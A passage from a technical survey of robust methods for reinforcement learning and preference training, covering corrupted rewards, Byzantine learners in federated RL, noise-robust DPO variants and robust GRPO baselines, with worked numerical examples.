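- The agent can start episodes from a distribution that already covers the states a good policy visits. If some of the cart's episodes started in room 3, it would keep collecting correct rewards there even after a false one had made it turn left.

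Without such a starting distribution, the agent has to explore. Zhang and colleagues analyse a method that adds a bonus for unfamiliar states and actions, but its loss is of order d²ε^(1/7), where d is the number of features. At ε = 1% and with ten features, d²ε^(1/7) is about 52.

### The robot tests

Zhang and colleagues tested a neural-network version on six simulated MuJoCo robots, with three random seeds. They built it on trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which is related to the natural policy gradient and limits how much each update can change the policy. In 1% of the episodes, the attack reversed the sign of the rewards and multiplied them by a factor between 1 and 64, chosen to do the most harm to the method under test.

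Under attack, plain TRPO failed on all six robots. The filtered version, attacked or not, matched TRPO's performance on clean data. The theorem does not require the learner to know ε, but the neural version uses an upper bound on it and deletes twice that share of the data at every update, even if all the records are correct.

The most harmful factor for TRPO was always 64. Under that attack the average reward is 0.99 − 0.01 × 64 = 0.35 times the true one, so the average gradient should still point in the right direction. The harm probably came from the extra variance, since one corrupted episode can dominate a batch. At a factor of 100, the average reward changes sign, and the simulated half-cheetah learned to run backwards with TRPO but forwards with the filtered version.

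The filter detected a larger share of the false data as the factor increased, as the variance argument predicts. On the humanoid, the hardest task, it missed more of the small corruptions, but these did little harm. Even plain TRPO learned normally with factors of 1, 2 and 4. But a factor of 4 only multiplies the average reward by 0.95, which does not change which policy is best. The experiment did not test small false rewards that all favour one action, which could be just as hard to detect and do more damage.

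### Clipping in PPO

PPO, a more widely used relative of TRPO, has no explicit filter, but its standard implementations clip several quantities. Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021) argue in *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* that this clipping works as an informal robust estimator.

PPO takes many gradient steps on each batch of data. As the policy moves away from the one that collected the data, PPO weights each record by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. A record's gradient is this ratio times the advantage times ∇log π(a|s). Garg and colleagues measured the kurtosis of the gradients on eight MuJoCo tasks. On fresh data, the tails became heavier as training went on because of the advantages, mainly large negative ones. On reused data, the ratios made the tails heavier still. If the policy chooses actions from a normal distribution and the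 new distribution is at least √2 times as wide as the old one, the ratio has infinite variance.

PPO gives a record zero policy gradient once its ratio has moved far enough in the direction that the advantage favours, usually above 1.2 for a positive advantage or below 0.8 for a negative one. A redescending loss treats extreme outliers in a similar way. But PPO's formula does not limit the gradient from a record with a negative advantage and a very large ratio. Standard implementations also clip the value function's loss and the norm of the whole gradient.

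Garg and colleagues found that the three kinds of clipping offset most of the extra heaviness that reusing data adds to the tails of the gradient distribution. This clipping does not remove extreme advantages, which are present from the first step on each batch. Clipping large negative advantages as well, with a threshold tuned for each task, improved performance on five of the eight tasks.

Next, they removed all three kinds of clipping and combined the gradients by median-of-means, taking the geometric median of the block averages. On seven tasks, this method did much better than PPO without clipping and came close to standard PPO, but did not beat it. The result therefore supports their explanation of clipping more than it supports replacing clipping.

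*Tracking the Median of Gradients with a Stochastic Proximal Point Method* (2024) shows that several known clipping methods are special cases of an algorithm that tracks the median of the gradients from step to step. One of them, centred clipping, limits how far each new gradient can move a running estimate, and is an iterative way of computing a geometric median. The paper proves convergence even when the gradients have infinite variance.

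None of this shows that PPO can withstand false rewards. Garg and colleagues used correct rewards throughout. If a false record has changed the direction of a batch's gradient, clipping the gradient's length does not correct that direction.

### When users react to the policy

A recommendation system changes what its users like, so each new policy changes the rewards and transitions. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic, 2025) studies repeated retraining in this setting under Huber contamination. The aim is a stable policy, which is a best response to the environment it creates.

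The method estimates each coordinate of a gradient separately, by averaging the fraction 1 − ε of values closest to the median. The error bound contains the factor √(SA) for S states and A actions, so it again grows with dimension. If the environment changes only gradually with the policy, retraining ends within order √ε of a stable policy, apart from terms that do not depend on ε.

Pollatos and colleagues tested retraining on an 8 × 8 grid with 1% corruption. Retraining with ordinary averages fluctuated more as the false rewards grew, while the robust version hardly changed. But they measured how much the solution changed between rounds, and a poor estimator can also be stable. Each record contributes a nonzero value only to the coordinate for its own state and action. There are 256 such pairs, so an average pair has 0.4% of the records and the median of its coordinate is zero. If the code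 follows the published formula, trimming 1% of the values then removes all the evidence about that pair.

### Gradients from many learners

In federated reinforcement learning, several learners train in separate copies of an environment and send their gradients to a central server, without sharing their raw data. A faulty or malicious learner can send anything. *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2021) introduces FedPG-BR, a method in which the server keeps only gradients that are close to a median of those it receives. It tolerates faults in fewer than half of the learners.

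If a share f of K learners is faulty, each learner needs about K^(−2/3) + f^(4/3) times as many episodes as one learner working alone, ignoring constants. With 30 learners, each needs about 0.10 times as many if none are faulty and 0.15 times as many if a tenth are. More data helps because each honest learner averages only correct episodes, so larger batches make the honest gradients nearly identical and the false ones easier to detect. More data would not help in this way if 1% of every learner's own records were false.

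The proof also assumes that the gradient from any single episode lies within a fixed distance of the true gradient. The heavy tails that Garg and colleagues found suggest that this distance can be very large in practice, in which case the filter must accept a wide range of gradients. Another weakness is that every learner must trust the server. *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (2024) removes the server by combining robust aggregation with a protocol for reaching agreement among the learners.

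Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, found that coordinate-wise medians, trimmed means and FedPG-BR can all fail when 30% of the learners are malicious. In a pole-balancing task, FedPG-BR's reward fell from 500 to 101. They restored it to 500 by dividing the learners into groups, training a separate policy in each and having the policies vote on every action.

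A theorem guarantees that the action chosen by vote cannot change if the number of malicious learners is at most about half the winning margin. With five groups, this covers at most two malicious learners, but the test had nine among 30, so the theorem does not explain the defence's success there. That success also depended on robust aggregation within the groups, since voting did not protect policies trained with plain averages.

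### The cost for large networks

SEVER needs a matrix with a row for every record and a column for every parameter. For 25,000 records, the batch size in the robot tests, and a policy with 10,000 parameters, the matrix takes up about one gigabyte. For 1,000 responses from a language model with 7 billion parameters, it would take up 28 terabytes. Zhang and colleagues list this memory requirement as an open problem. A program can find the direction of greatest variance without storing the matrix, but it must then process the whole batch several times for each round of filtering.

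The required sample size is also a problem. For a model with d = 7 billion parameters and ε = 1%, a sample of order d/ε means on the order of 700 billion records for one estimate. Real gradients often vary mainly in a few directions, which should reduce this number. But Diakonikolas and colleagues note that SEVER assumes correct gradients don't vary unusually much in any direction. If a language model rarely solves a certain kind of problem, correct records of its successes may stand out as much as false records, and the filter may delete them.

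Garg and colleagues' block method takes less computation because it needs only one gradient per block. For heavy-tailed but correct data, 25 blocks are enough to keep the chance of failure to one in a thousand, whatever the batch size. With 1% false records, however, each block can hold only about 50 records, so a batch of 10,000 needs at least 200 blocks.

Limiting the advantages and ratios takes almost no computation, since each record has only one of each, and these two values caused most of the extreme gradients in Garg and colleagues' tests. But the limits do not stop false records that have ordinary advantages and all push the policy in the same direction.

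## Do robust losses help with noisy human preferences?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses that human raters have compared. Raters make mistakes and disagree, and *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that 20–40% of preference labels are noisy. Filtering gradients takes a lot of computation for a large language model, but changing the DPO loss adds almost none, because the loss depends on each pair only through a single number.

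### The pull of a flipped preference

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every response has a hidden reward, and that raters prefer the first response to the second with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). A reward difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 0.85 gives 70% and 3 gives 95%.

DPO defines the reward of a response y to a prompt x as β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), where π is the policy being trained, π₀ is a frozen reference model, and a larger β keeps π closer to π₀. From these rewards, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the recorded label a probability p. The DPO loss is −log p, the usual cross-entropy for two classes. Each update makes the recorded winner more likely and the recorded loser less likely, with a weight proportional to 1 − p.

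Suppose the model correctly assigns a 95% probability to one response being preferred. A correct label has p = 0.95 and a weight of 0.05. A flipped label has p = 0.05 and a weight of 0.95, so it cancels 19 correct ones. The weight of a flipped label approaches 1 as the model gives that label a lower probability, but it never exceeds 1. Huber's score function also levels off without returning to zero.

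If the model is flexible and has enough data, random label flips weaken the preferences that DPO learns but do not reverse them, as with cross-entropy on other labels. Liang and colleagues show that flipping 20% of the labels changes a true preference of 70% to 62%.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

Two variants of DPO use an assumed flip rate c. Label-smoothed DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, gives the recorded label a weight of 1 − c and the opposite label a weight of c:

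−(1 − c) log p − c log(1 − p).

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, instead subtract the second term and rescale:

[−(1 − c) log p + c log(1 − p)]/(1 − 2c).

The debiased loss applies Natarajan and colleagues' correction for noisy labels with equal flip rates, so on average it equals the DPO loss on clean labels. DPO gives each pair a weight of 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for the labelled preference. With an assumed flip rate of c, label smoothing lowers this weight to 1 − p − c, while the debiased loss raises it to 1 − p + c/(1 − 2c). The debiased loss adds the same amount to flipped and correct pairs, and because correct pairs are more numerous, the increase exactly offsets the flips on average.

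If all raters agree and 10% of the labels are flipped, DPO learns a preference of 90%. With c = 0.1, the debiased loss restores it to 100%. Label smoothing can reduce overfitting, but it increases the bias, lowering the preference to 82%.

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error of the debiased policy is of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε), where d is the number of parameters, n the number of pairs and ε the rate at which labels are flipped. When 40% of labels are flipped, the factor 1/(1 − 2ε) is 5, so the same precision requires 25 times as many pairs as with clean labels. The theorem assumes random flips at a known rate, a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in known features, and a reference model whose responses cover those features well. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues choose the flip rate by cross-validation.

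### Losses that let go of contradicted pairs

Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), doesn't need to know what fraction of preference labels are flipped. Its loss is −b log(average of p^(1/b)), where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded preference and b is a tuning constant. Each pair's weight is (1 − p) × p^(1/b), divided by the average of p^(1/b). Although the method is named after distributionally robust learning, it gives badly fitting pairs less weight rather than more. Its theoretical guarantee is a bound on a worst-case risk.

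*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) derives influence functions for the DPO, label-smoothed and debiased losses. If the model's gradients are bounded, a loss is redescending when a pair's weight goes to zero with p, the probability the model gives to the labelled preference. With an assumed flip rate of c, a flipped pair that the model completely contradicts has weight 1 under DPO, 1 − c under label smoothing and (1 − c)/(1 − 2c) under the debiased loss, so none of the three is redescending.

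Their paper also says that Dr. DPO is not redescending, but the proof wrongly divides each flipped pair's weight by an average over the flipped pairs alone, whereas the gradient formula uses the average over the whole dataset. With the correct average, the weight goes to zero. Minimising the Dr. DPO loss over a whole dataset is equivalent to minimising Zhang and Sabuncu's generalised cross-entropy with q = 1/b. In practice, training code averages over a small batch, and if most of the batch is flipped, dividing by that average restores much of the weight that the flipped pairs should lose.

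Fujisawa and colleagues propose Hölder-DPO. The DPO loss fits the model to the data by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which penalises a low p very heavily. Hölder-DPO replaces this with a divergence that is less sensitive to outliers. Its loss is

−(1 + k) p^k + k p^(k+1),

where k is a positive constant, 2 by default. In the theory, this multiplies DPO's weight by p^k, so a flipped pair loses its pull as p approaches zero. The theoretical loss contains an integral over all possible pairs, which the program replaces with an average over the dataset. Differentiating the loss that it actually uses gives a weight of k(k + 1) p^k (1 − p)², which also goes to zero.

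The table compares the weights for c = 0.1, b = 1 and k = 2. For Dr. DPO, it omits the division by the average.

| Loss | p = 0.95 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Label-smoothed | −0.05 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Debiased | 0.18 | 0.63 | 1.08 | 1.12 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Hölder-DPO | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

An influence function describes the effect of only a small share of bad data, so it cannot explain good results when 40% of labels are flipped. The symmetry of the loss at the default k = 2 can explain them. The losses for a label and its opposite always add up to −1, which makes the loss symmetric in Ghosh and colleagues' sense, so randomly flipping fewer than half the labels does not move its minimum. With k = 1, the loss is (1 − p)² − 1, which is still redescending, but its minimum matches the proportions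 in the noisy data, as DPO's does.

### What the tests with flipped labels found

Fujisawa and colleagues first trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, and they kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1. They then flipped 10% to 40% of the labels in 10,000 training pairs. Hölder-DPO earned the highest average reward at every flip rate, and its reward fell only slightly as the rate rose. With 40% of the labels flipped, its reward was 0.90 with k = 1 and 0.94 with k = 2, which fits the symmetry argument.

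The next table gives win rates in per cent on multilingual conversations with 40% of the labels flipped. The paper calls the judge GPT-4, but its appendix lists GPT-4.1 nano, a much smaller model.

| Loss | Ministral, 8 billion parameters | NeMo, 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0 | 60.2 |
| Debiased | 57.4 | 59.9 |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6 | 62.0 |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1 | 64.7 |

Dr. DPO achieves about half of Hölder-DPO's gain over DPO on the smaller model, as one might expect if both are redescending.

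Liang and colleagues add a second term to the DPO loss, 1 − p, which is also symmetric. On the UltraFeedback preference dataset, adding this term lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate from 90.6% to 89.2% without added flips, but raised it from 82.7% to 86.3% with 40% flips. Their full method also discards the pairs with the highest loss and generates replacements. On a summarisation task, the full method beat DPO by 16 points even without added flips, so its overall lead does not measure robustness to noise alone.

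### Estimating how many labels are wrong

If a redescending loss ignores the flipped pairs, the trained model can help to count them. Fujisawa and colleagues estimate the clean share of the data as

(average of p) × (sum of p^k)/(sum of p^(k+1)).

If seven of ten pairs have p = 1 and three have p = 0, the average is 0.7 and the ratio is 1, so the estimated flipped share is 0.3. The method then marks the three pairs with the lowest p as mislabelled.

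The printed formula for the flipped share is the minimum of 0 and (1 − the clean share). The appendix repeats this formula but also proves that the estimated clean share never exceeds 1, so the formula would always return zero. Since the paper reports positive estimates, the minimum must be a misprint for a maximum.

A more basic problem is that the estimate measures how much p varies between pairs. Suppose 40% of the labels are flipped. If the model gives correct labels a probability of 90% and flipped ones 10%, the formula with k = 2 returns 0.35. If the probabilities are 70% and 30%, it returns 0.18. On the film reviews with 40% flips, the estimate was only 0.24. About 93% of the marked pairs were flipped, so the method found about 55% of all the flips.

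The formula can also give a positive estimate of the flipped share when every label is correct. For example, if the model gives half of the labels a probability of 90% and the other half 50%, the estimate is 0.13. The estimate also depends on k. On the film reviews, the best setting, k = 6, gave 0.41, but someone who did not know the true share could not tell that it was the best.

These problems make it hard to interpret the noise estimate for Anthropic's HH dataset, a collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. With no added flips, the method estimated the dataset's noise at about 25%. This agrees with earlier reports of inconsistent labels, and removing the marked pairs improved every training method that Fujisawa and colleagues tried. DPO on the cleaned data even beat Hölder-DPO on the original data. But when they inspected the removed pairs, they often found that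 both responses had answered a harmful request instead of refusing it. Such pairs may be useless for training, but calling their labels flipped is misleading because neither response is clearly better.

### Can a good model recognise a flipped pair?

Hölder-DPO's theory assumes that a model of the clean preferences would give flipped labels a probability close to zero. This is true when one response is obviously better. But if 60% of careful raters would prefer the first response, a perfect model gives the opposite label a probability of 40%.

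The assumption is realistic for the film reviews, where the classifier always chose the winner and the researchers removed close pairs. It probably also holds for their other dialogue test, where Hölder-DPO detected flips almost perfectly. In that dataset, GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers, so a model could recognise most flipped pairs from the style of the two responses.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a limit on detecting flipped labels when each pair has only one label. If a label is equally likely to be intact or flipped, even someone who knows the true preference probabilities will misjudge whether it was flipped in 30% of pairs with a 70% preference and 5% of pairs with a 95% preference. Finding every flip in a large dataset of n pairs requires a reward difference of order log n within each pair. For 10,000 pairs, log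 n is 9.2, which corresponds to a preference of 99.99%.

RW-DPO gives each pair a reliability w between 0 and 1 and models the probability of the recorded label as wp + (1 − w)(1 − p). A pair with w = 1 counts as in DPO, one with w = 0.5 has no effect, and one with w = 0 counts as if its label were reversed. Training estimates these reliabilities together with the policy. A penalty keeps w at exactly 1 unless p is clearly below 0.5.

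In simulations where only clear-cut pairs were flipped, RW-DPO marked 95% of the flips and 0.8% of the correct pairs. With a real language model and random flips, it marked only 30–31% of the flips and 11–13% of the correct pairs. At most half of the pairs it marked had been flipped. Detection here was much weaker than on the film reviews.

The table shows percentage win rates against a model trained by DPO on clean labels, from the same language-model test. Luo and colleagues used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and three random seeds. They gave the label-smoothed and debiased losses the true flip rate. PLC-DPO, another method from 2026, estimates whether each pair is correct, flipped or tied.

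| Method | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Label-smoothed | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Debiased | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

PLC-DPO did as well as RW-DPO even though its corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than by chance. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels were flipped. Much of their advantage may therefore come from preventing overfitting, and a high win rate does not prove that a method can find wrong labels.

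Two other studies also found benefits from limiting the weight of suspicious pairs. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset. Performance still deteriorated noticeably with the label-smoothed and debiased losses. Dr. DPO was the best of the earlier methods, but CompassDPO, which limits both the direction and the concentration of each batch's update, outperformed it. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested both random flips and flips that made shorter answers tend to win. Its method, which gives less weight to pairs whose preference is unstable under small changes to the model, beat the noise-robust alternatives in both tests. The length-dependent test is more realistic because raters' biases often follow such patterns.

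### What happens to minority judgements

When 30% of raters sincerely disagree with the majority about which response is better, their labels are not mistakes. But with one anonymous label per pair, no loss can distinguish those labels from random errors in a dataset where all raters agree and 30% of the labels are flipped.

The losses rest on different assumptions about why annotators disagree. When 70% of annotators prefer one response, DPO learns a preference of 70%, which is right if the disagreement is sincere. Hölder-DPO with k = 2 learns 100%, because its symmetric loss is smallest when the model is certain of the majority's choice. Liang and colleagues prove that the second term of their loss has the same minimum, and they keep some of the DPO loss partly to avoid discriminating against minorities. The debiased loss also learns 100% if c is 0.3.

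Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of robustness treats the majority opinion as the truth and minority opinions as noise. They defend this for tasks such as following instructions or removing toxic language, where people largely share a standard. There is little reason, for example, to preserve a rater's preference for an answer with an arithmetic error.

DPO does not protect minorities very well either. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either response. With β = 0.1, a DPO model that has learned the 70% preference exactly gives the majority's response about 4,800 times as often as the minority's. For a single pair of responses, learning a 100% preference instead would therefore change little in what users see.

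The stronger objection is that a robust loss may stop a model from learning the preferences of groups that differ from most raters on particular kinds of prompt. Suppose speakers of a regional dialect like replies that most raters would reject. At first the model gives their labels a low probability, perhaps p = 0.05. DPO gives these pairs a weight of 0.95, so the model can learn the exception. Hölder-DPO gives them about a seventieth of that weight, so the model may never learn it. Deleting the pairs from a shared dataset would remove the evidence of the exception for every model trained on it later.

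The same scores could also harm the raters. Fujisawa and colleagues suggest using mislabel detection to evaluate annotators and encourage better feedback. If raters' pay or continued employment depended on the scores, those with unusual but sincere views would have a reason to imitate the majority. For questions of opinion, Fujisawa and colleagues recommend methods that account for underrepresented groups. Collecting several labels per pair and recording who gave them would help more than changing the loss, because a consistent difference between groups is unlikely to be random error.

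### Outlier terms in reward models

Many developers train a separate reward model before the reinforcement learning. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Alexander Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a robust way to train this model, called R3M. It adds an adjustable shift to the reward difference of each pair and a penalty of λ per unit of shift to the loss, so most shifts stay at zero. When a label contradicts the reward model, the shift can account for it, so the label affects the model less.

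This is a form of clipping. With λ = 0.3, a flipped pair with a reward difference of −3 receives a shift of 3.85, which reduces its weight from 0.95 to 0.3, the maximum for any pair. R3M therefore minimises a Huberised version of the logistic loss. Its cap is lower than DPO's natural limit of 1, but a flipped pair's weight still does not fall towards zero as its reward difference becomes more negative. Menon and colleagues' negative result for clipped losses applies to linear reward models of this kind.

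According to Luo and colleagues, R3M's theory requires the number of outliers to grow more slowly than the dataset, so that their share tends to zero. This condition fails when raters keep making mistakes at the same rate. In the simulations with clear-cut flips, a similar method with penalised shifts flagged 99% of the flipped pairs but also 35% of the correct ones.

### Bounds for arbitrary corruption

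Randomly flipped preference labels average out, but this may not hold when an attacker chooses the changes. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Nika and colleagues (2025) allow an adversary to change a fraction ε of the preference data arbitrarily, including the behaviour that raters compare. They study multi-step linear problems like those in Zhang and colleagues' theory of offline learning.

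Their method first fits the reward by trimmed likelihood, searching for the parameters and the fraction 1 − ε of the pairs that together give the highest likelihood. This requires knowing ε. A robust offline method then finds a policy for the estimated reward. If the data cover every direction of the feature space, the policy's loss is almost proportional to ε, apart from factors for the number of features and steps.

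With weaker coverage, the data may not determine the reward. In that case, Mandal and colleagues collect all the rewards that fit the data about equally well and choose the one under which the best achievable value is lowest. If the data cover only what a good policy would do, the loss is of order ε^(1/4). At ε = 1%, that factor is 0.32, compared with about 0.01 under full coverage.

The computation can also be impractical. Under this weaker condition, the number of calls to the robust offline method grows as d⁵/ε³ for d features. With ten features and ε = 1%, that is about 100 billion calls, ignoring constants and the number of steps. Under a different coverage condition, a gradient-based method needs about 1/ε calls, or 100 in this example, and its loss depends less strongly on ε.

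## Do robust baselines help with faulty automatic graders?

Robust baselines can help when the automatic grader in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a reward model, which can give any score and may give a few that are far too high or too low. Other graders compare the final answer with a reference answer and record a pass or a fail. Robust baselines cannot separate false passes from true ones, because both receive the same score.

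### One extreme score in a group

In a group of G responses to one prompt, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) gives response i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m)/s,

where rᵢ is its reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the model writes 16 responses, eight good ones that score 1 and eight poor ones that score 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the good responses have an advantage of 1 and the poor ones −1. If the grader mistakenly gives one of the poor responses a score of 100, the mean rises to 6.75 and the standard deviation to 24.1. The overrated response then has an advantage of 3.87, the good responses −0.24 and the other poor ones −0.28. The update therefore makes the good responses less likely, almost as strongly as the other poor ones.

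A larger error would hardly change these numbers. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* that no advantage in a group of G responses can exceed √(G − 1), which is √15 ≈ 3.87 for 16 responses. As the false score grows, its advantage approaches this limit and all the others approach −1/√15 ≈ −0.26, so the differences among them vanish. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore limits an outlier's influence, as Huber's score function does. But GRPO also reduces the influence of the good points to almost nothing, whereas Huber's estimator leaves it intact.

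### A median baseline

*MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) replaces the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation. The purpose is to save computation by sampling fewer responses per prompt. With only two or four responses, the group's mean depends heavily on which ones the model happens to produce, so a fairly good response can receive a negative advantage. To measure the harm from such errors, Kim reversed the signs of some advantages at random. Reversing 5% of them lowered accuracy by about 4%.

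The method samples an extra response to make the group's size odd, so that the median is one of the scores. The response with that score has an advantage of zero and can be left out of the update, so the update takes no more computation than before. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of a model with 1.7 billion parameters rose from 78.9% to 83.5% with groups of two and from 81.3% to 84.0% with groups of four. With groups of eight it rose by less than 0.1 points. Sampling an extra response but keeping the mean gave only 79.7% with groups of two and 80.4% with groups of four, so the extra response does not explain the gain. But Kim's tables are inconsistent about whether the groups of two had one extra response or two.

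These tests measured random variation in small groups, with graders that worked normally. The method only partly protects against a false score. If five responses score 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and a false 100, the median is 0.5 and the median absolute deviation is 0.3. The advantages are −1.67, −1, 0, 1 and 332. The four correct scores keep their order and spacing, but the influence of the false score has no limit.

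Li and colleagues prove that a robust centre alone cannot solve both problems. If each advantage is the distance from the centre divided by a scale that the whole group shares, either the scale stays bounded and the outlier's advantage grows without limit, or the scale grows with the outlier and the contrast among the other responses disappears.

### Bounding the distance from the centre

Their own method, RoVR-GSPO, transforms the distances before it computes the scale. It splits the group's rewards into blocks, finds the centre of each block with a smooth version of the Huber loss, and combines the block centres with a more efficient variant of the median. It then replaces each reward's distance u from the combined centre with

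u/√(1 + (u/κ)²),

which is close to u for small distances and never exceeds κ in size. Finally, it divides by the root mean square of the transformed distances.

The table applies this to the 16 responses in the example, with κ = 1 and a single block.

| Method | Good responses | Poor responses | Overrated response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, all scores correct | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| GRPO, one false score | −0.24 | −0.28 | 3.87 |
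| Robust centre only, one false score | 0.01 | −0.03 | 4.00 |
| Robust centre and bounded distances, one false score | 0.69 | −1.08 | 2.01 |

The robust centre gives the good responses a positive advantage again, but the gap between good and poor responses is still only 0.04. Bounding the distances raises the gap to 1.77, close to the original 2. The overrated response still has the largest advantage in the group.

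Li and colleagues found the same pattern with scores from a real reward model. They took 5,000 saved groups of 16 responses and shifted one score at a time by up to 16 times the standard deviation of all the scores. The largest shift was more than 100 times the typical spread within a group. At that shift, GRPO kept 3.6% of the original contrast among the other 15 responses, the robust centre alone kept 3.5%, and the full transformation kept 52%. The full transformation kept almost the same amount, 53%, when the shift was a quarter as large, because the outlier had already reached the bound.

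The method loses about half of the contrast because κ was 1, about six times the typical standard deviation within a group. With κ that large, an outlier could still nearly double the scale. As with the Huber threshold, the right κ depends on the spread of the good data. A smaller κ would preserve more contrast but also shrink correct scores that lie far from the rest.

The contamination test did not retrain any model. In separate training runs with the graders' ordinary scores, Li and colleagues compared RoVR-GSPO with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that computes one probability ratio per response. RoVR-GSPO also uses a robust average of the tokens' contributions to this ratio. When a reward model graded answers during training, RoVR-GSPO's average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks was higher than GSPO's by 3.97 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.96 points for a 7-billion-parameter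 model. With a pass-or-fail grader, the gains were 2.08 and 1.27 points.

The change to the rewards contributed only a small part of these gains. On the smaller model, with the reward model as grader, it raised the average by 1.00 point when used alone, while the change to the ratios alone raised it by 2.20. Two thirds of that 1.00 point came from one competition, AIME 2025, where the gain equals one more problem solved out of 30. The training results therefore give little evidence that protection against extreme rewards improves a model when the grader is working normally.

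### Why a false pass is not an outlier

With a pass-or-fail grader, a false pass has a reward of 1, the same as a true pass. Any baseline that depends only on the group's rewards gives both the same advantage. These errors are label noise. The wrong reward is an ordinary value, so only the content of the response can reveal the mistake.

On hard problems, a correct pass can look more like an outlier than most errors do. If exactly one of 16 responses passes, its advantage under GRPO is √15 ≈ 3.87 and each of the others has −0.26, the same values that an infinitely large false score would produce. If the pass is correct, a method that discards extreme advantages would remove the most useful response in the group, which may be the only example of a successful solution.

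*Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes a further problem with a median baseline in this setting. When rewards are pass-or-fail, the median is the reward that most responses received. On a hard problem the median is 0, so before scaling, passes have an advantage of 1 and fails have an advantage of 0. On an easy problem the median is 1, so passes have an advantage of 0 and fails have an advantage of −1. The model therefore learns only from its successes on hard problems and only from its failures on easy ones.

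With the mean as baseline, the policy learns from both passes and fails. If four of nine responses pass, the mean is 0.44, so each pass has an advantage of 0.56 and each fail has −0.44, and the positive and negative advantages sum to the same size. The median is 0, so with it as baseline only the four passes have a nonzero advantage. If one more response passed, whether correctly or through a grader error, the median would rise to 1, and only the four remaining fails would have a nonzero advantage.

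Decugis and colleagues derived this objection from the formula. In their experiments with a related method, too much weight on successes made the model's output less varied. Too much weight on failures sped up early learning but later reduced the range of problems the model could solve in a hundred attempts. A median baseline switches between the two kinds of imbalance from problem to problem, so their effects may partly cancel. Kim also found improvements on competition mathematics, where the accuracy reward was 2 or 0, so the imbalance does not prevent the model from learning.

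Kim's choice of scale causes a separate problem with pass-or-fail rewards. In an odd-sized group, more than half of the responses share the median's value, so the median absolute deviation is always zero. If the code follows the published formula, it then divides by a tiny constant meant only to prevent division by zero. This makes the nonzero advantages enormous unless gradient clipping or the optimiser scales them down.

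### Correcting for known error rates

Since pass-or-fail errors are label noise, the corrections for known flip rates apply to them. In 2020, Jingkang Wang, Yang Liu and Bo Li used such a correction for rewards in Q-learning, with a table of the probabilities that one reward turns into another. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, adapted the approach to policy gradients and RLVR. Their backward correction is

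corrected reward = (recorded reward − false-pass rate)/(1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate).

The false-pass rate is the probability that a wrong answer passes, and the false-fail rate is the probability that a correct one fails. With 10% false passes and 20% false fails, the correction changes the reward for a pass from 1 to (1 − 0.1)/0.7 = 1.286 and the reward for a fail from 0 to (0 − 0.1)/0.7 = −0.143. A correct answer passes 80% of the time, so its average corrected reward is 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1, which equals its true reward. A wrong answer passes 10% of the time, so its average is 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0, which also equals its true reward.

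This correction has no effect in standard GRPO because it only shifts and rescales the rewards, and GRPO then subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. If four of 16 responses pass, the advantages are 1.73 for a pass and −0.58 for a fail, with or without the correction. Cai and colleagues therefore divide by a fixed or slowly changing scale instead of the group's standard deviation. For each response, they subtract the average corrected reward of the other responses in the group.

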